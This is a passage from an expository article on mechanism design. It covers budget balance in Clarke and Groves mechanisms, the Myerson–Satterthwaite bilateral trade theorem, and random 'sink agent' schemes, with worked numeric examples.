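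Assuming continuity rules out yes-or-no projects, where the choice changes abruptly. For these projects, the Clarke mechanism collects nothing if nobody is pivotal. If a fence is worth about 1 to each of two neighbours, they build it and pay nothing, and this remains true if their valuations change slightly. The payments therefore typically fail to sum to zero when the group can adjust an amount smoothly, but such failures may be unusual when it chooses between two options.

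Tierney (2016), in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, studies how often somebody could gain by lying under rules that always choose Pareto optimal outcomes. The paper identifies a large set of quasi-linear exchange economies where, under every such rule, there is an economy arbitrarily close to any in the set in which somebody could gain by lying. For typical economies outside that set, some of these rules ensure that nobody can gain by lying in nearby economies.

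### Looser limits on the money

A group might accept an unbalanced budget if it knew that the surplus would never exceed some limit. In 2016 Yi and Li showed that no fixed limit is possible if agents may have any valuations. A group with more at stake might be able to afford to lose more, so Yi and colleagues let the limit depend in any way on what the chosen option is worth to each agent. They proved that no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism that never runs a deficit can keep the surplus within such a limit.

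To see why, suppose the fence is worth either r or −2r to each of the two neighbours, where r is positive. If either objects, the group does nothing, which is worth 0 to both, so the limit on the surplus at those profiles is a number c that does not depend on r. W is 2r when both want the fence and 0 otherwise, so the alternating sum is 2r. If there are no deficits, the surpluses at the two profiles where the neighbours disagree must add up to at least 2r. At least one of these surpluses is therefore r or more, which exceeds c when r is large enough, so the group can lose any amount of money even when it decides to do nothing.

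Voluntary participation is one such limit. If staying out is worth zero, nobody may pay more than the chosen option is worth to them, so nobody may pay anything when the group does nothing. If deficits are also ruled out, nobody may receive anything in that case either. The payments are therefore zero whenever a neighbour objects, and the alternating sum forces a deficit of 2r when both want the fence. When valuations can be negative, no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee both voluntary participation and no deficit.

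Outside money solves the problem only if there is a lot of it. Yi and colleagues showed that the impossibility remains even if an outsider covers deficits up to a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of the chosen option's total value, as long as the multiple is less than n − 1. A multiple of n − 1 would pay for the most expensive of the earlier schemes, in which each agent receives the others' total reported value.

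Their argument relies on options that can be worth a large negative amount. If every option is worth at least zero to everyone, the surplus under the Clarke mechanism never exceeds the total value of the chosen option, because no agent pays more than the option is worth to them. A fixed limit on the imbalance is still impossible, even in an ordinary auction. In Yi and colleagues' example, three bidders each want one of two identical objects. The first values an object at either 0 or θ, the second at 0 or 2θ, and the third at 0 or 3θ. The alternating sum of W over the eight possible profiles is θ in size, so the imbalance at one or more of these profiles must grow without limit as θ grows.

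### The surplus in large groups

These results concern the worst case. Green and colleagues asked how much money the Clarke mechanism would collect on average. In their model, N people decide on a project that costs nothing, and each person's value for it is an independent draw from the same distribution. They proved that if values are centred on zero, with most of them close to it, the expected surplus grows only in proportion to √N, so the expected surplus per person falls towards zero as N grows.

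If values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected surplus from a group of N people is about 0.2σ√N. For σ = 100, a group of 100 people would pay about 200 in total, or 2 each. A group of 10,000 would pay about 2,000, or 0.20 each. If the average value is not zero, the expected surplus per person shrinks much faster as the group grows, because one person can rarely reverse the decision. But the government could then predict the right decision without asking anybody, so Green and colleagues regarded an average of zero as the important case in practice.

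The surplus per person is small in that case, but so is the benefit per person of asking people what the project is worth to them. The group gains nothing on average if it always accepts or always rejects the project. If it follows honest reports, the expected gain is about 0.4σ√N. The surplus is about half of that gain, however large the group is, so the mechanism wastes about half of the benefit of making the right decision if nobody can use the money.

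The losses also vary widely around their average. With 10,000 people and σ = 100, somebody is pivotal in only about 3 per cent of decisions. But if the values for and against the project almost cancel, thousands of people can be pivotal at once, and together they may pay about 400,000. Green and colleagues showed that the total payment cannot exceed half the sum of everyone's values, counting negative ones as positive.

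Green and colleagues left open whether the result holds for every distribution with a mean of zero. In *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (1998), Córdoba and Hammond credit Rob, in *Asymptotic efficiency of the demand revealing mechanism* (1982), with extending the result to more general distributions, and Mitsui, in *Asymptotic efficiency of the pivotal mechanism with general project space* (1983), with extending it to infinitely many options. Córdoba and Hammond also write that the expected total surplus falls to zero as the group grows, but under Green and colleagues' assumptions that is true only if the average value is not zero.

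The assumption of independent draws is doubtful for many public decisions, since a recession or an epidemic can change what everybody wants. Hellwig (2021) allows such a common shock, with values independent once the shock has occurred. The surplus still converges to zero in probability, so a surplus above any given size becomes very unlikely as the number of participants grows. Córdoba and Hammond knew of no comparable result for exchange economies in 1998, and they cite a theorem by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson that suggests why. If a strategy-proof exchange rule satisfies several other conditions, including voluntary participation and equal treatment, people can trade only in proportions fixed in advance, so the rule cannot respond to how much they want to trade.

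A large group also weakens each person's reason to be honest. In the example with 10,000 people, each person is pivotal about once in 300 decisions, so careless or false reports rarely leave that person worse off. Paying everyone an equal share of the surplus would balance the budget but give people a reason to misreport. But Green and colleagues found that if people expect the others' values to follow a normal distribution with mean zero, their best reports approach the truth as the group grows.

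In *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, Green and Laffont (1977) proposed asking only a random sample of the population. In the basic Groves scheme they studied, each person in the sample receives the others' total reported value if the project goes ahead. The cost of these payments grows with the square of the sample size, while the harm from a wrong decision grows with the population. Even if the payments count as a complete loss, the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one of their calculations, values vary widely between people and the government has no idea whether the average is positive or negative. The best sample is then 238 people out of a million, or 1,300 out of 100 million. Each sampled person is more likely to affect the decision than in a vote of the whole population, and people who want to collude have more trouble finding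 one another. But the decision is efficient only for the sample, and the people left out may have preferred the other option.

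## Weaker incentives and voluntary trade (1979–1983)

No mechanism is strategy-proof, efficient and budget balanced when agents may have any valuations. Strategy-proofness requires honesty to be an agent's best choice whatever the others report, even if nobody expects those reports. In 1979 Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (*Incentives and Incomplete Information*) required only that honesty be best on average. They found payments that meet this weaker condition and sum to zero for every profile of reports.

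### Honesty that is best on average

An average needs probabilities, so the model treats each agent's valuation as a random draw from a distribution that everyone knows. Agent i knows vᵢ and the distribution of the others' valuations, but not the valuations themselves. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every agent i, every true valuation vᵢ and every alternative report v′ᵢ,

E[vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[vᵢ(f(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)],

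where E is the average over the others' true valuations v₋ᵢ. An honest report may turn out worse than a lie for some v₋ᵢ, provided that it is at least as good on average when the others are honest.

The averaging makes new payments possible. Assuming that the others are honest would change nothing by itself, since any report could be an honest one, as with Groves and Loeb's firms.

Groves payments give agent i the others' total reported value of the chosen option, which depends on everybody's reports. Arrow's and d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments replace it with an expected value,

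gᵢ(vᵢ) = E[Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ))],

which depends only on agent i's report. Agent i receives this amount, and the other n − 1 agents share its cost equally. Agent i's payment is therefore

pᵢ(v) = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ gⱼ(vⱼ) − gᵢ(vᵢ).

The payments sum to zero because the other n − 1 agents pay each gᵢ in equal shares. Agent i cannot affect its share of the others' rewards. Its own reward equals the others' expected value from the choice, so agent i wants to maximise the expected total value. An honest report does this because f then selects the outcome with the greatest total value for every v₋ᵢ.

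Two residents choosing the size of a park show the difference. As before, resident i values x hectares at θᵢx − x²/2, so the efficient size is the average of θ₁ and θ₂, and no strategy-proof payments can balance the budget with only two residents. Suppose each preferred size is an independent draw between 0 and 12 hectares, with all sizes equally likely. The reward works out as

gᵢ = 22.5 − (θᵢ − 6)²/8,

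and resident 1 pays g₂ − g₁, or

p₁ = [(θ₁ − 6)² − (θ₂ − 6)²]/8.

The resident whose preference is further from the expected 6 hectares pays the other. If resident 1 wants 4 hectares and resident 2 wants 10, they build 7, and resident 2 pays resident 1 (16 − 4)/8 = 1.5.

Without payments, resident 1 would report 2 instead of 4, because resident 2 wants 6 on average and the expected size would then be 4. With the payments, reporting 2 costs an extra 1.5, and honesty is best on average but not in every case. If resident 1 learned that resident 2 would report 10, reporting 2 would reduce the park to 6 hectares and raise resident 1's utility from 5 to 6.

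### What the balanced payments require

Unlike in a Groves mechanism, the designer has to know the distribution to calculate the rewards. Suppose the designer still uses 6 hectares as the average, but the residents know the true average is 10. A resident who wants 4 would then do best to report 2, even if the neighbour is honest.

The proof also requires that each agent's beliefs not depend on its own valuation. Otherwise, if an agent misreported its valuation, the designer would calculate the reward from the beliefs that go with the reported valuation, while the agent would judge it by the beliefs that go with the true one. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called this independence condition very restrictive. They showed that when each agent has finitely many possible valuations, efficient, balanced mechanisms also exist for a much larger class of beliefs.

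Some agents may prefer not to take part. A resident who wants no park can expect one of 3 hectares, which does them harm worth 6 on average, and can expect to pay 3. Anyone who wants less than about 2.5 hectares would rather have no park. However, both residents would sign up before they know their own preferences, because each then expects a gain of 21. *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998) credits Laffont and Maskin with showing that participation is possible at this earlier stage. But people usually know what they want before anyone invites them to join a mechanism.

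### Honesty for people who expect the worst

*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) weakens strategy-proofness differently, without requiring a distribution of valuations. The designer publishes a menu of payment rules before anyone reports. Afterwards, a procedure that ignores the reports selects one of them. Agents know the menu but not the probability of each rule, and they judge every possible report by the rule that would cost them the most.

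Suppose three bidders bid 9, 6 and 1 in a second-price auction. Bidder 1 wins and pays 6. The designer can replace this payment with a menu of two rules:

| | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Bidder 3 pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rule A | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the bids, rule A collects the second-price payment and divides it between bidders 2 and 3, while rule B gives it to bidder 1. Rule A is therefore always worst for bidder 1, and rule B is always worst for the other two. Each bidder's worst rule charges them exactly what the second-price auction would, so honesty remains optimal for a bidder who considers only the worst case.

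The result depends on bidders being this pessimistic. If bidder 2 bid 8.90 instead of 6, rule A would give them 4.45 instead of 3, and rule B would still charge them nothing. A bidder who looks only at rule B is indifferent between the two bids, but one who knew the other bids and gave rule A any weight would raise the bid. The bidders also must not know the probabilities of the two rules. If they did, their expected payments would sum to zero, as the payments do under each rule, so they could not all equal second-price payments that sum to 6. Odahara also assumes that bidders cannot learn the probabilities through repetition or fully insure themselves against the selection, and suggests the method for one-off settlements.

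Partial knowledge of the probabilities makes the sums larger. With a menu of three rules, each with a probability of at least 30 per cent, Odahara's formula would charge bidder 1 either 24 or −6 and bidder 2 either 18 or −12. Bidder 2 might pay 18 after losing an auction in which they had bid 6. But when bidders know only which rules are possible, nobody ever pays more than in the original auction.

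Odahara proves that menus of this kind, in which each agent's worst rule does not depend on the reports, can balance a mechanism's payments only if those payments never run a deficit. In a trade between one buyer and one seller, the payments sometimes do run a deficit, so these menus cannot balance them.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A seller owns an object that is worth c to him, and a buyer values it at b. The efficient choice is to trade whenever b exceeds c. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used the weaker, Bayesian form of incentive compatibility and also a weaker form of voluntary participation. Each trader, knowing only their own valuation, must expect not to lose from taking part, but may lose in some cases. The theorem is as follows:

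If b and c are independent, each has a positive probability density over an interval, and the interiors of the two intervals overlap, then no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism with voluntary participation and a balanced budget always produces efficient trade.

By the revelation principle, no form of bargaining can do better, whether it takes one round or many. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the theorem by direct calculation. The proof below follows Krishna and Perry in comparing every mechanism with a Groves mechanism. Let b and c each take any value between 0 and 1.

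The comparison uses payoff equivalence, which extends revenue equivalence to Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms. As in Holmström's proof, a slight rise in the buyer's value affects utility only through the value of the chosen option, which here means only if there is a trade. Expected utility therefore rises at a rate equal to the probability of trade, and a buyer with value b expects

U(b) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵇ P(t) dt,

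where P(t) is the probability that a buyer with value t gets the object. P depends on when the mechanism trades, not on its payments, so two mechanisms that always make the same choice can differ only in the constant U(0). The same is true of the seller. In general, Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, showed that at this stage every efficient Bayesian mechanism gives agents the same expected utilities as some Groves mechanism.

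In one Groves mechanism, the buyer pays c and the seller receives b whenever b exceeds c. A buyer with value 0 and a seller with cost 1 cannot gain from trade, so each has zero utility. In any other efficient mechanism with voluntary participation, these two must expect at least zero utility. By payoff equivalence, every other buyer and seller must then expect at least as much as in this Groves mechanism.

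When a buyer with value b trades with a seller with cost c under the Groves mechanism, each gains b − c, although the trade creates only b − c in total. The mechanism therefore runs a deficit of b − c. For example, if the seller's cost is 4 and the buyer's value is 10, the Clarke payments lose 6. Every efficient voluntary mechanism must have an expected deficit at least as large as the Groves mechanism's, so none can balance the budget.

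If b and c are uniform on [0, 1], b exceeds c half the time, and when it does, the average difference is 1/3. The expected gain from efficient trade is therefore 1/6, which is also the smallest expected subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

The intervals must overlap because otherwise a fixed price may solve the problem. If the seller's cost is at most 5 and the buyer's value is at least 10, they can always trade at 7. A fixed price can also work when there are gaps in the possible costs and values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. Trade is efficient only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, and at a price of 2 they trade in exactly that case. This fails if values in between have even a small probability, since a buyer with a value of 1.9 should also be able to buy from a seller with a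 cost of 1 but would refuse to pay 2.

### A test for other decisions

Krishna and Perry turned the comparison into a general test for independent valuations on convex domains. For each agent, they find the valuation that would make the agent most reluctant to take part, and set the Groves payments so that an agent with this valuation is just willing to. An efficient, balanced and voluntary Bayesian mechanism exists if and only if these payments do not run a deficit on average.

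If the VCG payments run a deficit, payoff equivalence rules out every alternative. If they don't, one can start from the balanced payments of Arrow and of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and add fixed transfers between the agents. These transfers don't affect incentives because they don't depend on any report, and there is enough money to make everyone willing to take part.

A problem passes the test whenever no option is worth less than zero to anybody and staying out is worth zero. The Clarke payments then leave no deficit, so a company could divide scarce resources among its divisions efficiently, with their consent and without any money leaving the company. The two residents' park fails the test, with an expected deficit of 18. A resident who wants no park expects to lose 9, and a fixed transfer from the neighbour would not help, because the neighbour might not want a park either.

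Public projects that cost money also fail, because voluntary payments don't cover the cost, as happened with the farmers' irrigation channel. *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2004) cites a stronger result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, that the probability that any feasible mechanism provides the public good goes to zero as the number of people grows.

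### The best that a balanced budget allows

If some efficient trades have to fail, the least harmful ones to lose are those with small gains. To see how many must go, take the uniform case again. By the formula for U(b), a buyer expects at least the sum of the probabilities of trade at all lower values. Averaged over all buyers, this comes to 1 − b for each trade. Sellers likewise expect at least c for each trade. These amounts cannot exceed the gains that the trades create, so, on average over the trades that take place,

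b − c ≥ (1 − b) + c,

which means that b − c must average at least 1/2. Under efficient trade the average is only 1/3.

If the traders exchange the object only when b − c is at least k, the average gain per trade is (1 + 2k)/3. This reaches 1/2 when k = 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that trading exactly when b exceeds c by at least 1/4 gives the greatest expected gain that a balanced, voluntary mechanism can achieve. The difference d = b − c has density 1 − d for positive d, so the expected gain is

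∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

This is 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the 1/6 available.

A simple game achieves it. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium in which a seller with cost c names 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b names 2b/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.3 and the value is 0.8, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.62, and they trade at about 0.53. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. The traders misstate their valuations in this game, but rules that made them report honestly could not raise the expected gain.

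A fixed price of 1/2 does almost as well. The traders exchange the object only if c is below 1/2 and b is above it, which happens a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 1/8, three-quarters of the maximum, and the mechanism is strategy-proof. Weakening the incentive condition adds only 1/64 to the expected gain here. More generally, McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can achieve at least half of the possible gains if the median cost is below the median value.

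A profit-maximising broker who controlled the trade would block more of it. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the broker would let the two trade only if b exceeded c by at least 1/2.

The theorem assumes two people with quasi-linear utility, and both assumptions matter. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) replaces quasi-linear utility with the assumption that people want the object more as they grow richer. Efficient trade is then possible if utility does not respond too strongly to private information. The paper also cites several earlier papers in which trade approaches efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, the reverse of what happens with public goods.

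### Trading two assets

Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two agents and two different assets, where each agent privately knows the value of either asset alone and of the pair. They apply the same deficit test and find that the result depends on who owns the assets and whether the assets are complements (worth more together than separately) or substitutes (worth less together).

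| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent owns both | Impossible | Can be possible |
| Each agent owns one | Can be possible | Impossible |

Suppose each of two agents owns one patent. Either patent alone is worth at most 1, while the pair is worth between 10 and 12, so it is always efficient for one agent to have both. If the pair is worth 12 to agent 1 and 11 to agent 2, then under the Groves payments that keep the most reluctant owners willing to trade, agent 1 pays 10 and agent 2 receives 1, leaving a surplus of 9. The surplus is never less than 8, so the agents can trade efficiently without outside money. This is possible because each agent gives up something of little value and might turn out to be the buyer.

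If agent 1 owned both patents, the only question would be whether to sell the pair. The problem would then be the same as for a single object, so the impossibility would hold again.

The result is less clear-cut when one agent owns both assets and they are substitutes. Such an owner may gain by giving up one asset, which makes participation cheaper to secure. But Figueroa and Skreta allow a pair to be worth less than one of its assets alone, as when a patent carries maintenance fees, and they note that their assumptions about the possible values matter for some of the results. When the two assets are identical, efficient trade is possible if each agent owns one but not if one agent owns both.

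### What a designer would have to know

All these results assume independent valuations. If valuations are correlated, a designer who knows the joint distribution can make agents bet on one another's reports. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean devised bets on which an honest agent breaks even on average and a dishonest one loses money. The money from the bets has to go somewhere, and if it goes to another agent, that agent may misreport to make the first one look dishonest.

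Kosenok and Severinov found the conditions under which the group can settle the bets internally. The distribution must satisfy both Crémer and McLean's condition and another, which Kosenok and Severinov call identifiability. Identifiability requires that whenever false reports change the overall distribution of reports, at least one possible report rules out that the agent who makes it was the only one who lied. If there are at least three agents, and none has more possible valuations than there are combinations of the others' valuations, almost every distribution meets both conditions. The group can then have efficiency, balance and voluntary participation together. The result requires even more of the designer than the payments of 1979 did. It also assumes that each valuation goes with one particular set of beliefs about the others, which Kosenok and Severinov accept may not always hold.

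In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) returns to strategy-proofness and asks how little the designer could know. Agents may value the options in any way, except that they all value the status quo at zero. The designer has information only about W, the greatest total value the group can attain.

A mechanism can choose efficiently, keep participation voluntary and avoid a deficit if there is a known number r such that W is either zero or between (n − 1)r/n and r. The group leaves the status quo only if some option has a total value of at least (n − 1)r/n. Each agent then pays (n − 1)r/n minus the others' total reported value, and ends up with W − (n − 1)r/n.

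Suppose two landowners are settling a boundary dispute, and the designer knows that any possible gain lies between 50 and 100, so that r = 100. The best settlement is worth 90 to one owner and −20 to the other. The first pays 50 + 20 = 70 and the second receives 90 − 50 = 40. Each owner is left with 20, and the payments leave a surplus of 30. To balance the budget as well, the designer would have to know that W was exactly 70. With r = 70, the first owner would pay the second 55, and each would keep 35.

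Nakamura proved that, for any value of r, neither requirement can be relaxed to allow more profiles. Honesty stays optimal even if the designer's information is wrong, so the reports reveal the mistake, but the other properties can fail. If W were really 40, the owners in the example would leave their dispute unsettled, although settling it would be efficient. If W were 120, each would end up with 70, and someone else would have to provide the missing 20.

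## Giving the money to an agent whose report is ignored (1979–2011)

Under the Clarke mechanism, the three neighbours choose option B, which is worth 50 to them, and their payments leave a surplus of 30. No efficient, strategy-proof mechanism can always avoid a surplus or deficit if every member may have any valuation. But the group can give the money to someone whose report does not affect the payments. The recipient could be an outsider with no interest in the choice, a member whose preferences everyone already knows, or a member whose private preferences the rule ignores. Only the third kind of recipient can make the choice worse, because the rule ignores that member's preferences.

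| Who takes the money | Do their preferences affect the choice? | Is the choice efficient? | Condition of the impossibility theorem that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | They have none | Yes | The money stays among people who may have any valuation |
| A member with known preferences | Yes | Yes | Every member may have any valuation |
| A member whose report the rule ignores | No | Not always | The choice is always efficient |

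### Why the budget balances without a loss of efficiency

Groves payments balance the budget if

Σᵢ hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = (n − 1)W(v) for every v.

This is usually impossible because W depends on all n private reports, while each hᵢ leaves one out. Now suppose everyone knows agent k's valuation. W then varies only with the other members' reports, and hₖ may depend on all of those. The group can choose every other hᵢ freely, for example as in the Clarke mechanism, and set

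hₖ(v₋ₖ) = (n − 1)W(v) − Σᵢ≠ₖ hᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

Since vₖ is fixed, the right-hand side depends only on v₋ₖ, as a Groves payment requires. The payments sum to zero at every profile, the choice is efficient and honesty is still optimal. Narahari states this as a possibility theorem that needs only one member with known preferences. The impossibility proof does not apply here because it compares two possible reports from every agent, and agent k has only one.

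Agent k receives whatever the others pay. If everyone knows that agent 3 values B at 20, the neighbours choose B and agent 2 pays the usual Clarke charge of 20, which goes to agent 3. Agent 1 pays nothing. The three agents' utilities are 0, 10 and 40, which add up to the full 50.

The group must not learn agent 3's valuation by asking agent 3. If it relied on agent 3's report, agent 3 could gain by reporting 11 instead of 20. B would still win, by 41 to 40, but agent 2's charge would rise to 29 and agent 3 would collect the extra 9.

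The same formula covers an outsider if we add them to the group as an agent known to value every option at zero. Green and Laffont (1979) describe the government or planner this way, as an "artificial agent" whose utility is the money it receives. Whether this solves the problem depends on whether we count the outsider's money. If the neighbours pay 30 to a stranger, their own total is still 20, and the sum is 50 only if we include the stranger's 30. Counting the recipient's money is natural in an auction, where the seller supplied the object, but less so when friends are choosing a film.

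### Who covers a deficit

Whoever takes any surplus must also cover any deficit. In the basic Groves scheme, where each neighbour receives the others' total value, an outsider would owe 100 for a decision worth 50. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* calls these payments infeasible in typical settings, where there is no outside funding. Clarke payments avoid a deficit when the options do not depend on who takes part.

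For a public project with a cost, however, Green and Laffont mention the possibility of treating the government as an artificial player that values the project at minus its cost. The three farmers would then pay the government 70 in Clarke payments towards an irrigation channel that costs 90. The budget formally balances, but the government loses 20.

In a trade, a member with known preferences can be more useful than an outsider. Suppose a seller with a cost of 4 sells to a buyer with a value of 10. If both numbers are private, the Clarke payments leave a deficit of 6, which an outsider must cover. If everyone knows the seller's cost, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 4, so there is no deficit. The seller needs no extra reward for honesty because he has nothing to report.

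A member whose preferences the rule ignores would have good reason to refuse to cover a deficit. If two traders made a sale and charged the deficit of 6 to a third, the third would be better off not taking part. The rest of this section therefore covers only decisions where Clarke payments never run a deficit.

### From a sample to one excluded member

Often there is no suitable outsider and nobody's preferences are known. The group can then leave one member, called the sink agent, out of the decision, run the Clarke mechanism among the others, and give the sink their payments. The sink cannot gain by lying because the sink's report is ignored, and the others cannot gain by lying because they face an ordinary Clarke mechanism. The result is strategy-proof and balanced, but it selects the option that is best for the others, which may not be best for the whole group.

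Nath and Sandholm call the ignored agent who receives the money a "sink" for brevity, and they trace the idea to Green and Laffont's random samples. But in the sampling proposal that Green and Laffont first circulated in September 1974, people outside the sample paid taxes to fund Groves subsidies for the people in it. Green and colleagues instead considered using the Clarke mechanism on the sample, so that the people left out would receive the money.

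A sample can also improve the quality of the reports. In *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, Green and Laffont suppose that people must spend time or money to find out what a project is worth to them. In a larger sample, each person is less likely to change the decision, so a smaller proportion make the effort. In their model, the others report zero, which is what they expect the project to be worth to them on average. These reports do no harm unless people who find it easy to work out their preferences tend to want different things from everybody else. Paying people for the effort may not help, because no one can check that they have made it.

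Gary-Bobo and Jaaidane (2000), in *Polling mechanisms and the demand revelation problem*, developed the sampling idea into a "polling mechanism" that gives any surplus from the sampled people to the rest. It is strategy-proof, balances the budget, and is approximately efficient if the population is large. The designer does not need to know how preferences are distributed.

Leaving out only one person is usually better in a small group. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2016) attributes this version to Green and Laffont's 1979 book. If a group of n people uses it to allocate a single object, and each is equally likely to be the sink, the person who values the object most gets it with probability 1 − 1/n, and the person with the second-highest value gets it otherwise.

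Boi Faltings, a computer scientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed random exclusion for social choice in general at a workshop in 2004. The published version, *A Budget-balanced, Incentive-compatible Scheme for Social Choice* (2005), reports that random exclusion left agents significantly better off than Clarke payments did on randomly generated problems. Faltings's patent, *Social choice determination systems and methods*, gives an example with four tenants who must agree on three features of a renovation. The best combination is worth 4 to them in total, but the Clarke payments also come to 4, so they gain nothing. With random exclusion, the tenants' total gain is 3, 4, 1 or 4, depending on which tenant is left out. The average is 3, and even the lowest total is more than they gain under the Clarke mechanism.

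### The neighbours with a random sink

If the three neighbours draw the sink at random, with equal chances, these are the possible results:

| Sink | Option | Payment to the sink | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Agent 3's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | B | 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Agent 2 | A | 20 from agent 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent 3 | A | 30 from agent 1 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
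| Average | | | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |

The neighbours choose the less valuable option two times out of three, but they waste no money. Their expected total utility is 43.3, compared with 50 − 30 = 20 under the Clarke mechanism. Each neighbour also does better on average than under the Clarke mechanism, where their utilities are 0, 10 and 10.

A random sink can leave the highest bidder worse off than if the revenue left the group. Suppose five bidders jointly own an object that they value at 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6. In a second-price auction whose revenue leaves the group, the highest bidder gains 5 and the others nothing. With a random sink, the highest bidder expects to gain 7 and each of the others 3. But if the highest bidder valued the object at 40, a random sink would reduce his expected gain from 25 to 23. Faltings's patent shows, for three bidders, that the highest bidder prefers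 the random sink only if his value is at most twice the second-highest, and the same condition holds for larger groups.

The group must choose the sink without looking at the reports, for example by drawing lots or taking turns. Suppose the neighbours tried to limit the damage by always excluding whoever reported the smallest stake. Honest reports would make agent 3 the sink, A would win, and agent 2 would get nothing. If agent 2 reported 19 instead of 30, agent 2 would become the sink and collect 20 from agent 1. Nath and Sandholm show that a more careful rule can also fail. Their rule selects as sink a member whose preferences could not change the choice, or draws a sink at random if there is no such member. A member can gain by misreporting because the report affects the chance of becoming the sink.

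### How much value exclusion can lose

In 2011, Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues proved in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms* that if every agent values every option at zero or more, choosing the sink agent uniformly at random gives an expected total of at least (n − 1)/n of W(v).

To prove this, let aᵢ be the option that the group chooses when agent i is the sink. Agent i values aᵢ at zero or more, so its value to the whole group is at least its value to the others, which is W(v₋ᵢ). The others could have chosen the efficient option f(v), so W(v₋ᵢ) is at least what f(v) is worth to them. Hence

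Σⱼ vⱼ(aᵢ) ≥ W(v₋ᵢ) ≥ W(v) − vᵢ(f(v)).

Adding this up over all n possible sinks gives a right-hand side of nW(v) − W(v) = (n − 1)W(v), because the members' values for f(v) sum to W(v). Each agent is the sink with probability 1/n, so dividing by n gives the result.

For the neighbours, the guarantee is two-thirds of 50, or 33.3, below the 43.3 they expect. The worst case arises when only one member cares about the choice. The group then ignores that member's preference once in every n draws on average, in which case it may get nothing.

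The guarantee fails if valuations can be negative. Suppose a fence is worth −10 to one neighbour and 4 to each of two others. The efficient choice is not to build it, for a total of zero. If the objector is the sink, the other two build the fence and the group loses 2. Adding 10 to every valuation makes the theorem apply without changing the decision, but W is then 30, so the theorem guarantees only an expected total of at least 20. The guaranteed fraction therefore depends on where the zero of the valuation scale is set.

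### Public projects

Guo and colleagues' results on projects with a known cost C depend on the choice of zero. They assume that the members' values are not negative and that the members already have the money, so each member keeps a share C/n if the project is not built. Building is then worth T, the sum of the members' values, and not building is worth C. For the farmers, building the channel is worth 100 and not building it is worth 90.

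Under the Clarke mechanism, the farmers build the channel but pay a surplus of 30, which leaves them with 70, less than if they had done nothing. In general, the mechanism guarantees only 1/n of the greatest total, a result Guo and colleagues credit to Hervé Moulin. They point out that a group could get the same guarantee by building whenever at least one member votes to build.

With a random sink, the guarantee is again (n − 1)/n. In Faltings's version, the group builds if the project's total value to the members other than the sink is at least their share of the cost, (n − 1)C/n. Guo and colleagues found that any threshold from (n − 2)C/(n − 1) to C gives the same guarantee and that no threshold gives a better one.

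They improved the guarantee to n/(n + 1) by mixing two rules. With probability 1/(n + 1), the group builds regardless of the reports. Otherwise, it draws a sink and builds only if the project is worth at least C to the other members. The first rule can build a project worth less than it costs. The second never does, but it sometimes rejects a good one.

If T is less than C, the expected total under the mixture is

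T/(n + 1) + nC/(n + 1) ≥ [n/(n + 1)]C.

If T is at least C, the threshold rule gives at least (n − 1)T/n on average, so the expected total is at least

T/(n + 1) + [n/(n + 1)] × [(n − 1)/n]T = [n/(n + 1)]T.

Guo and colleagues proved that no other mixture of thresholds has a higher guarantee.

For the farmers, the mixture builds the channel with probability one half, so they expect 95 out of a possible 100. They would have 90 without any mechanism, so the mixture secures only half of the available gain of 10. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee any fraction of the gain. If the channel were worthless to all three farmers, the mixture would still spend 90 on it a quarter of the time.

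### Sharing the sink's role

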